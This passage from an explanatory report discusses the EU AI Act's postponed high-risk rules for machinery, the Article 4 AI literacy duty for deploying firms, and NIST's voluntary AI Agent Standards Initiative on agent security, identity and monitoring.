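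Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The criticism of the wait is fair, but moving machinery did not cause all of it, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028. The move added a dependence on the Commission finishing its work on time, and on Parliament and the Council not objecting. Section 1.1.9 will still apply from January 2027, whether or not a machine contains AI.

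Article 4 of the AI Act does apply to the workshop as a user. It requires firms that deploy AI systems to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Teaching staff how to stop the arm and read the mail log would be a sensible start.

### NIST's voluntary initiative

The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach to standards for agents. In February 2026 CAISI launched a programme to help agents "function securely" for their users, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

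In the initiative's first consultations, comments on securing agents were due by 9 March, and comments on a paper about agents' identity and permissions by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished standard by early October 2026. The questions to the public included how to monitor agents, trace their actions and respond to incidents, so a later guide could cover much of what the workshop needs.

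The initiative does not bind manufacturers or users. Pillsbury expects it may still influence what large buyers and financial regulators demand, as NIST's earlier frameworks have done. Large buyers could then write a voluntary standard into their contracts with the workshops that supply them.
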